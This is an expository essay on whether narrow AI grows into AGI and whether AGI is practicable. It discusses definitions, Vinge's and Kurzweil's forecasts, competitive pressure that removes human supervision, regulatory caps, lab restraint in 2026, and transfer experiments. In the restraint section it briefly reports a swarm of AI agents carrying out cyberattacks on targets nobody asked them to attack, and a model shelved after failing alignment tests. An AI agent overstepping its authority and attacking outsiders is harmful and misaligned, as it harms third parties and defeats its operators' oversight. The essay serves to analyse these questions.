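# Whether limited AI leads to artificial general intelligence, and whether AGI is practicable at all

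## What limited AI, AGI and the singularity forecasts mean

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers have wanted to build one since at least the summer of 1956, when a group met at Dartmouth College to work out how machines might use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The term first appeared in 1997 and spread after about 2002. Most of the AI that people built in the meantime did much narrower tasks, such as playing one game or helping someone with a job that the person still controlled.

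Some people hold that limited AI will grow into AGI whether or not anyone plans it, and others deny this. In a separate dispute, sceptics hold that nobody can build AGI, or at least not in the way that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast. People in both disputes often use the same words for different things, and some of the disagreement goes away once they define their terms.

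### Narrow AI and enhancement-oriented AI

Narrow AI does one task or a few. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) traces the narrowness of such systems to the way engineers make them. The engineers choose the tasks beforehand, and much of their work goes into collecting and labelling examples for each one. On this account, a model that learns twenty tasks at once is still narrow, because its engineers chose all twenty beforehand.

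Enhancement-oriented AI assists a person who stays in charge. MYCIN, which Ted Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and a physician was supposed to make the decision. MYCIN was also narrow, since it covered only infections. A system can be both because narrowness concerns the range of tasks, while enhancement concerns who decides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies a self-driving car as narrow, yet such a car replaces the driver instead of assisting one. A system with a very wide range can also work as an assistant. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel uses OpenAI's Astra model and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, as the journalist George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026.

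Limited AI includes both assistants and systems designed for one task, but their limits are removed in different ways. An assistant stops being an assistant as soon as its user stops checking its work, which requires no technical advance, whereas nothing a user does will turn a chess computer into a translator.

### Where general-purpose models fit

Today's best-known AI systems don't fit neatly into this scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "general-purpose AI" as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots that run on large language models are the familiar example. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI and said that several existing models already qualified as general-purpose. These systems therefore form a middle category, with a much wider range than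 Deep Blue but not necessarily as capable as a person.

Language models blur the line between limited AI and AGI because they get their range from learning a single task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this task, which looks as narrow as chess, is special because predicting text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

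A model that learns from a narrow source can still attempt a broad range of tasks. A user can describe a new task in the prompt, with a few worked examples or none, and the model attempts it without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig illustrate this by defining an invented word, "equiantonyms", as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and then asking for some. They also point out that models can translate between two languages even when their training data contained no translations between that pair.

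Evidence from humans gives this idea little support. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so in humans language is a separate faculty. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. That may well be right, but then researchers have to measure the breadth of these models directly, because they can't infer it from what language does for people.

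Generality is also different from strength. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, as Musser puts it, were barely articulate and yet general. Decades of improvement made chess programs stronger but no more general, which is a reason to be careful with any argument that infers greater generality from better performance.

A language model is a fairly striking example of limited AI turning general if we judge by its training task, but mostly not if we judge by its builders' purpose. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so it can hardly have moved toward AGI by accident.

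### Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's forecast

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, gave the idea of a singularity its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). By the singularity he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Progress would then speed up sharply, because the new minds could create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. Existing models of how the world works would stop applying. Vinge credited the core of the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

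Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that one may reasonably consider the users themselves superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

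The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates mainly on that trend. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years." Because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising things within thirty years, Vinge then gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stated no probability, but the date range can be checked, and it is still open in December 2026.

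He called the first route AI and contrasted it with intelligence amplification (IA), which raises human ability through networks and interfaces instead of building a separate mind. He thought IA was already under way, though most of its developers did not recognise it as such. He argued that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get a perfect score on any existing written intelligence test. The projects he proposed included chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He saw the fastest progress in the Internet.

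Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. The hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on a working mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. Because IA keeps a person in the system throughout, assistance tools could bring about Vinge's singularity without anyone building an AGI. He added that advances in AI would often have applications in IA, and vice versa, so these tools could also help develop AGI.

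Vinge also described how he might be wrong. He took seriously the arguments of the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose against machine minds. He also considered that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. If the neuron conjecture was right, they might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. In either case, he wrote, there might never be a singularity, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. He seems to have conceded more than he needed to, because Searle's and Penrose's objections to minds in machines don't apply to the biological route, and probably don't apply to the intimate interfaces.

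In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil kept to his long-standing forecast that AI will reach human level by 2029. He expects a machine to pass a strict Turing test by then, conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He expects the singularity around 2045, and uses the word for a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and expand their intelligence millions of times over. In his 2005 book, summarised in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected researchers to learn the software of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain while computing power grew exponentially.

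### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says "AGI is coming" or "AGI is a fantasy" may have any of these in mind:

1. AGI is possible in principle, so neither logic nor physics rules it out.
2. AGI is practicable, so people can obtain the knowledge, data and resources to build it.
3. Work on limited AI leads to AGI even if nobody aims at it.
4. AGI arrives in the form that Vinge and Kurzweil described.

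If limited AI leads to AGI, then AGI is practicable, and anything practicable is possible. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a machine could be consistent with every law of physics and still need more computing than anyone will ever have. Momentum and the forecasts are also independent of each other. AGI might emerge from office software in 2070 with no runaway afterwards, or a laboratory that set out to build it might succeed on Kurzweil's date. Vinge came close to linking practicability to momentum when he wrote that if the singularity can happen it will, because competition makes every advance in automation too valuable to pass up. This is a separate argument that needs its own support.

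The forecasts also do not fully agree with each other. Vinge expected a sudden event that might surprise the researchers who caused it, and he thought the human era would end soon after. Kurzweil expects people to be part of the change and to improve their own cognition fast enough to adapt. AGI could be developed without either forecast coming true.

Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, thinks it is practicable but seems to doubt that limited AI will lead to it unaided. He expects machines to surpass people, and he told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". But he and his colleagues took up AGI as a cause during a slump in the field, because they thought researchers needed to dream big again. They would have had little reason to do this if they had expected ordinary applied work to produce AGI by itself. He also says that Astra, though useful to him, lacks a creative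 spark, but this is evidence about today's products rather than evidence against AGI.

Evidence also needs to be matched to the claims it affects. A sound proof that machines cannot think would refute all four claims, while a missed date in Kurzweil's timetable weakens only the last. A good reply to Searle establishes only the first.

### Why the answer depends on the definition

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is an AGI under one published definition and falls far short under another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, writing about GPT-4's generation of models, treat generality as the decisive property, meaning the ability to perform competently on tasks that the designers never envisioned. They compare these models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer although it was slow and unreliable. On this view, the models still count as AGI,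 though they are poor examples of it because they invented citations and got simple sums wrong.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system counts as AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%. It earned eight of the ten points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing or long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from recent experience. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% but still had zero for memory storage. A model with full marks on everything else and no such memory would score 90% and would not be an AGI.

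The two camps could agree on every fact about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether it was an AGI. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim a week after they made it. He later co-authored the Hendrycks paper.

Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compared definitions of AGI more systematically, by applying them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric definitions, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions the result was indeterminate because evidence that the systems had replaced workers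 was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is better read as a worked example than as a measurement. It is useful mainly for showing that a phrase like "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, on which tasks, or with what access and effort. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

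The definition of AGI affects which of the four claims remain in dispute. If GPT-4's kind of generality is enough, AGI has been practicable since 2023, and the remaining disputes are about how it came about and what follows. If the standard is a well-educated adult's full range of abilities, GPT-5's score in 2025 left open whether AGI was practicable, and later systems have to be tested afresh. Some people also require consciousness, so they can accept everything that AI systems do and still deny that any of them is an AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would leave consciousness out of the definition, arguing that nobody knows how to measure it and that it would not change a system's measured competence at any task.

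## The argument that competition pushes limited AI toward generality

The claim that limited AI leads to AGI even if nobody aims at it needs a mechanism, and the usual candidate is competition. Vinge put the idea in a sentence: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Each advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever adopts it.
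2. Anyone who forgoes the advance loses ground to rivals, so a ban in one place only moves the work elsewhere.
3. The next advance worth paying for usually widens what a system can do or reduces how much a person supervises it.
4. Enough advances of this kind add up to AGI, provided that AGI is practicable.

Vinge argued for the first two steps directly, and thought they would hold even if every government understood and feared the danger. He also gave a version of the third. He wrote that any safety rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so people competing with each other would favour the unrestricted one.

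The fourth step holds only if AGI is practicable, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts that. European princes competed for centuries to employ alchemists, but their competition didn't make it possible to turn lead into gold.

The third step also combines two changes, wider scope and less supervision. The evidence that competition reduces supervision is much better than the evidence that it widens scope.

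### Why agents displace tools

A tool AI gives a person information to act on, while an agent takes the actions itself. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Most software works out the best action before anything is done, so programmers can leave the action to a person. Karnofsky expected AGI to work this way by default.

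Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable, partly for economic reasons and partly because of how machines learn.

Keeping a person in the process becomes an economic problem as the program improves, because the person becomes the slowest part. In an invented example, a program drafts a contract in sixty minutes and a lawyer checks it in ten. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 10.6 minutes, and the lawyer accounts for 94% of it. Further improvements to the program can never make the job more than seven times faster than it was originally, but removing the lawyer would make the 10.6-minute job almost eighteen times faster. The owner therefore gains more by removing the person as the program gets better. Branwen applies the same reasoning to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the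 delay in each decision, a firm that keeps the overseer can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, while rivals without one can.

In chess, people actually held the tournaments for human-computer teams that Vinge had proposed. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the human players, who no longer had to be grandmasters, mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings beforehand. Nobody planned this shift, and it happened in a project meant to amplify human intelligence.

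Human supervision remains worthwhile while a program makes too many errors to work alone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, says that general-purpose systems have remained tool-like partly by design but largely because they weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. He points out that a program that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a twenty-step task correctly only about half the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 98% of the time. Supervision can therefore seem permanent for years and then disappear fairly quickly, once programs are reliable enough that checking them is no longer worthwhile.

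Branwen argues that being able to choose what to learn from helps an agent learn. For example, items might be arranged along a line, with a label that changes from "no" to "yes" at some unknown point. A program given random examples needs on the order of a thousand to place that point to within a thousandth of the line, while one that chooses which item to ask about needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining stretch each time. He also cites DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

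Branwen adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is right about what is possible, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of building agents, and Branwen grants that they are harder to implement and can need much more computing to train. Large language models also fit his argument poorly, because they got most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text that they didn't choose. Developers now add reinforcement learning (training by reward), and it isn't obvious which method contributes more.

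The economic argument that competition creates pressure toward generality seems sound, but other forces can outweigh that pressure. Branwen accepts that law or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Airliners, for example, still carry pilots, though he doubts that pilots make flights safer on balance.

### Whether competition also widens scope

Chess programs that play without human help still only play chess, and trading software that runs without an overseer still only trades. Showing that competition leads to AGI therefore requires a separate argument that it widens the range of tasks a system can do.

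One such argument extends the bottleneck reasoning from minutes to tasks. If a program does nine tenths of a job, the employer still has to pay a person, so the last tenth becomes the most valuable part to automate. That tenth also tends to consist of unfamiliar cases, which a narrow system can't handle. Aguirre thinks the prospect of replacing workers entirely explains the money going into AGI. As he describes the AI companies' reasoning, an individual won't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but an employer will pay that much to replace the individual's labour, and labour costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion. A general system can also be sold in every sector, so its maker doesn't have to choose one.

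That explains well why companies want AGI, but it gives less support to the claim that AGI will arrive without anyone aiming for it, because the prize gives investors and executives a reason to pursue it. Aguirre notes that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to develop AGI. Such competition can make it very hard to stop people from trying to build AGI, which is different from office software becoming generally intelligent without anyone intending it.

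### The arithmetic of several routes

Vinge drew further confidence from having four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, networks, interfaces and biology). If one fails, another may succeed.

Even if each of the four routes is unlikely to succeed, it can be likely that at least one will. For example, if each had a 30% chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance that all four fail would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be 76%.

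But Vinge says the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so they aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hardware improves enough, that each of the three then has a 60% chance of succeeding, and that none succeeds otherwise. Each route still has a 30% chance on its own. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 47%, and adding the biological route brings the total to 63%. If the three hardware routes either all succeeded or all failed, the total would be 51%.

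Dependence between the routes can also support Vinge's argument. In the same example, anyone who learns that the hardware has arrived should raise the chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds from 47% to 94%. Having several routes matters most to someone who is already confident that their shared requirements will be met.

A more basic problem with using this argument for AGI is that Vinge's conclusion concerns greater-than-human intelligence of any kind, and a person with an improved brain or a close interface with a computer isn't an AGI. Only the first route clearly leads to AGI, though the second might. The other routes make his singularity considerably more likely but add little to the probability of AGI from the AI route alone.

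### Specialised machines in the market

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts, drew the opposite conclusion from the same market. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation. People have long automated intelligence piece by piece, starting with arithmetic and moving on to accounting and typesetting, and each piece improved enormously without making the others any better. Szabo expects AI to continue this way. He argues that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialised machines would easily beat it at every task anyone would pay for. He also doubts that general intelligence exists, since many machines and animals do things the human mind can't.

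Some evidence supports his view. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, and that systems of this kind are superhuman at what they do. Nobody would choose a chatbot over AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. The high cost of running large models is also pushing companies toward smaller and more specialised ones.

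However, companies often make these smaller models by distillation, which means training them to reproduce what a larger general model does. In these cases, the general model has to come first. The human economy is somewhat similar. A surgeon and a tax lawyer have very different skills, but both learned them with the same sort of general-purpose brain. Although the market rewards specialised skills, it has never selected for people who can learn only one thing.

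Some apparently narrow tasks also turn out to need broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving. A fairly small system can drive well most of the time, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive understanding of the world. Rare tasks are another difficulty for Szabo's argument, because it doesn't pay to build a separate machine for something that comes up twice a year. A general system can also use specialised ones, as a chatbot can call a calculator, so the two needn't compete in the way Szabo describes.

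His argument is strongest for common, well-defined tasks with plenty of data, and much weaker for the other work people do. The evidence on transfer separately covers how specialist and general systems compare in experiments.

### Drexler's services model

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a much fuller account of an economy of separate systems. Drexler observes that AI research is itself made up of tasks, which AI systems can take over one by one. As they do, developing new systems gets faster. Eventually the available services include developing new services, so when an unfamiliar task turns up, the existing systems produce something that can do it. He calls the result comprehensive AI services. In this picture, agents are one kind of product, and neither progress nor broad capability depends on a single self-improving agent.

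Drexler answers the bottleneck argument by saying that people can guide and monitor research from outside its central loop, so their oversight need not slow it down. This works for research, where somebody can inspect a finished product before using it, but not for trading, where trades can't wait for inspection. He also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines, since AI that offers better options serves them well enough.

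*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes the opposite expectation. In the chapter's example, an executive whose rivals use AI to decide faster keeps getting good advice from AI, and the executive's role shrinks to approving it. The disagreement is about whether speed or control matters more at the top of an organisation. The chess and trading examples don't settle it, because the people in them had no goals beyond winning and profit.

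A comprehensive set of services could count as AGI, even though no single service would. The set would match people across most cognitive tasks and handle unfamiliar ones by developing new services. A user who typed in a request and got a good answer couldn't tell whether one model or ten thousand had produced it. Drexler's subtitle describes the services "as General Intelligence".

Whether the set of services counts as an AGI depends largely on how long it takes to develop a new service and how much human help that requires. If a team of engineers has to spend six months on every unfamiliar task, the set is an industry, and people supply its generality. If the process takes minutes and no engineers, it is hard to see what a single AGI could do that the set couldn't, and the set is an AGI by the definition used here. Aguirre, who sets a higher standard and also requires an AGI to be highly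 autonomous, would probably not count it as one as long as people kept control of it.

So Drexler opposes the momentum claim less than he first appears to. He rejects the idea that progress leads naturally to a single agent with goals of its own, but he expects ordinary work on limited systems to lead to general capability, and says that such capability would make dangerous AGI agents easier to build. His description of the components has proved less accurate. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after his report. There are now many AI services, as he expected, but many of them run on a few broadly trained models that companies adapt to each use, so much of the generality is inside the components.

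### Whether people can stop at tools

Aguirre accepts most of the competition argument, including that no company or country can easily stop alone while others race. But he argues that outsiders could stop the race, and he calls the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

He locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Tool AI, in his sense, lacks at least one of these or comes with guarantees that people can control it. Governments would keep developers on the tool side of the line by several means:

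- a cap of 10^27 operations on the computing that goes into any model, which was more than any system had used when he wrote in March 2025;
- a cap of 10^20 operations per second on the rate at which a model runs;
- strict liability for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for systems that are weak, narrow or passive;
- licences that demand stronger safety guarantees as capability rises.

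Vinge's claim that a ban only hands the advance to someone else assumes that someone else can get the means. Aguirre replies that advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Designers could also build chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing permission to use them. He also points out that armies have chosen never to field cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though doing so is probably feasible.

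This is a serious answer to the second step of the argument, but it may not last. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, after five years a developer could do with 10^27 operations what had taken almost 10^29. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more and cheaper hardware.

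Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* also objects that nobody knows which changes would turn limited AI into AGI. In 2021 four DeepMind researchers proposed that reinforcement learning, given powerful enough learners, could be sufficient for general intelligence. Most of their colleagues disagreed, but nobody could rule it out. A cautious government would then have to restrict the scaling up of such systems without knowing which modifications count as scaling up. Almost any project to improve AI could be the one that produces AGI, and halting all of them seems extremely unlikely. Aguirre concedes part of this. He writes that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

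Even if the threshold for AGI is unclear, a government can set a limit well below the range where it might lie, as with speed limits. Such a limit would also forbid some harmless and useful systems, which gives every developer a reason to lobby for a higher one. The objection does partly support the momentum claim, because if builders can't tell which improvement will produce AGI, one of them could produce it while aiming at something more modest.

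### Acts of restraint in 2026

Until recently this was mostly an argument about hypothetical choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the leading developer Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The attacks matter for the choice between tools and agents as well as for safety, because an agent that attacks outsiders is a liability to its owner, so removing supervision doesn't always bring an advantage.

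The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, Avery Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

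These are counterexamples to the crudest version of Vinge's argument, which says that nobody ever passes up an advantage. No security incident preceded the six-week delay, and Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half of its lead by waiting that long.

However, they are weak evidence against inevitability. Both companies changed when they would release a model, but neither gave up on making models more general. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's decision also has a commercial explanation, because a model that fails alignment tests may be a worse product. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build it first, a reason close to Vinge's second step.

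Holding back for a few weeks also doesn't show whether a company that did so for longer would lose its place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The leading company can survive a delay that might ruin the company in fourth place. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

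Amodei argues that competition can also favour restraint. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in the strategy he is describing, but the mechanism is plausible, because competition rewards whatever buyers and employees care about, which may include safety.

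A company can take only the first of the three steps in his September plan on its own, which is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Limiting the pace of progress requires agreement among companies and then among states, and some of the agreement among companies would be legally difficult without government support. Lexie White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the September call while policymakers remained divided. Eva Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic.

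## Whether training on one task produces ability on others

Companies competing to automate work will keep trying to widen what their systems can do. Whether this leads to AGI depends partly on how far ability at some tasks carries over to others. According to an old objection, success at a narrow task isn't even evidence of progress toward a general machine.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the name "first-step fallacy" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. The fallacy is to imagine a continuum from the earliest programs to real intelligence, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress toward a moon landing.

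The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes both brothers and lists this fallacy first among four that make predictions about AI overconfident. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3, all announced as steps toward something much larger. She thinks such steps disappoint because programs often learn shortcuts, statistical associations in the training examples that give right answers for the wrong reasons and fail when the situation changes. She still considered getting machines to transfer what they had learned to new situations an open problem. Dreyfus attributed the difficulty to a lack of common sense.

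Mitchell's fallacy is real, but it shows only that success on a narrow task isn't enough to infer progress toward general intelligence. The first rockets to leave the atmosphere were also a long way from the moon, and they were progress. Height alone doesn't distinguish a rocket from a monkey in a tree, so one has to look at how each got there. Mitchell's examples include both Deep Blue, whose design led to nothing more general, and GPT-3, whose successors are today's general-purpose models.

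Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that narrow successes bring general intelligence no closer at all. Programs can deduce conclusions from rules, and they can generalise from many examples, which is induction. But people also constantly use abduction, which is guessing at the explanation of a particular surprising fact. Larson holds that nobody knows how to program abduction and that no amount of deduction and induction will produce it. On his account, engineers who succeed with narrow systems are solving the easier problems.

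Tests of performance bear on Larson's claim that work on narrow AI brings us no closer to general intelligence. That claim would be hard to maintain if training on one subject reliably improved performance on subjects that had little in common with it. A defender of Larson could always say that a successful system was only doing induction on a larger scale, and tests of performance can't refute that.

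### The core AGI hypothesis

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, restates the "core AGI hypothesis" he named in 2014, which holds that creating and studying intelligences with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. Most researchers around the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, have worked under some version of this hypothesis. Goertzel contrasts them with people who became enthusiastic about AGI after the recent successes of neural networks and who tend to expect that improving those networks will gradually lead to AGI.

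Goertzel agrees with the other side that generality comes in degrees, that no real system, human beings included, has unlimited generality, and that language models cover a huge range of tasks. But he denies that improving the same design can produce human capability, at least with the amount of computing that people can obtain. He thinks a language model could be a significant part of an AGI that also had other components.

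He calls the language models of 2023 "closed-scope". They could do many of the tasks that people had written about on the Internet, a range so much wider than any one person's that users mistook it for open-ended ability. People, by contrast, keep inventing tasks. Much of what the Internet now documents is work that nobody knew how to do a century ago.

If training a model on mathematics makes it better at programming, that is evidence against Larson's view but not Goertzel's, because the Internet is full of both. Goertzel's view is challenged only when models succeed at things their training text barely covers. AI systems have since provided some evidence of this by proving theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. He could reply that a new proof in an established style is still within the scope of the training text, but then it becomes unclear what would fall outside it.

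### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can test transfer directly by taking a broadly trained language model, training it further on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 downloadable models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. The exceptions differed mainly in how they had been trained.

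To check this, they trained one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions by a larger model, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own attempts and received a reward when the final answer was correct. These are some of the scores, in percent:

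| Test | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics about equally well, but supervised training made it worse at many other tasks. The reinforcement-trained model got better at programming, although its reinforcement training included no programming problems. Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning had changed it less than supervised training had.

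Their summary measure of transfer is less reliable than the individual scores. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics, and for reinforcement learning it came to about 80% on other reasoning tests. Almost all of that comes from a single planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained the same base model on problems from the same collection. Their ACPBench score after training was similar, at 66.1%, but their score before training was much higher, at 54.3%. The untrained model in the earlier study probably scored low because the scoring program did not accept the form of its answers. If so, most of the measured gain came from presenting answers in an accepted form rather than from better planning.

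Cheng and colleagues got more mixed results. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the Qwen model improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six. It got better at programming contests but worse at using software tools, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When they gave the same training to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, it improved on only four of the 14 tests. Its score for using tools rose by nine points, whereas Qwen's had fallen by eight.

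Supervised training also did better here than in the earlier study. It brought Qwen to 63.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 33.1% for reinforcement learning, and it scored higher on GPQA too. But it again lowered scores much more on other tests, and Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. So it seems fairly safe to say that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less, but whether it improves the model's other abilities depends on the model and the test.

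### Why the same training helps on some problems and hurts on others

Cheng and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified mathematical model in which a language model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reward makes the language model use successful strategies more often. This change spreads more strongly to problems that the language model treats as more similar.

Suppose a model can use two strategies, algebra and checking cases one by one, and trains on only one problem. Training raises algebra's share on that problem from 20% to 80%, a multiplier of 4, and cuts case-checking's share from 80% to 20%, a multiplier of ¼. A new problem has an overlap of one half with the training problem, so each multiplier is raised to the power of one half, giving 2 and ½. If the model used algebra on the new problem 30% of the time before, it now does so 0.3 × 2 / (0.3 × 2 +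 0.7 × ½), or 63%, of the time. This is a clear improvement if algebra works on the new problem, but if only case-checking works, the chance of choosing a good strategy falls from 70% to 37%.

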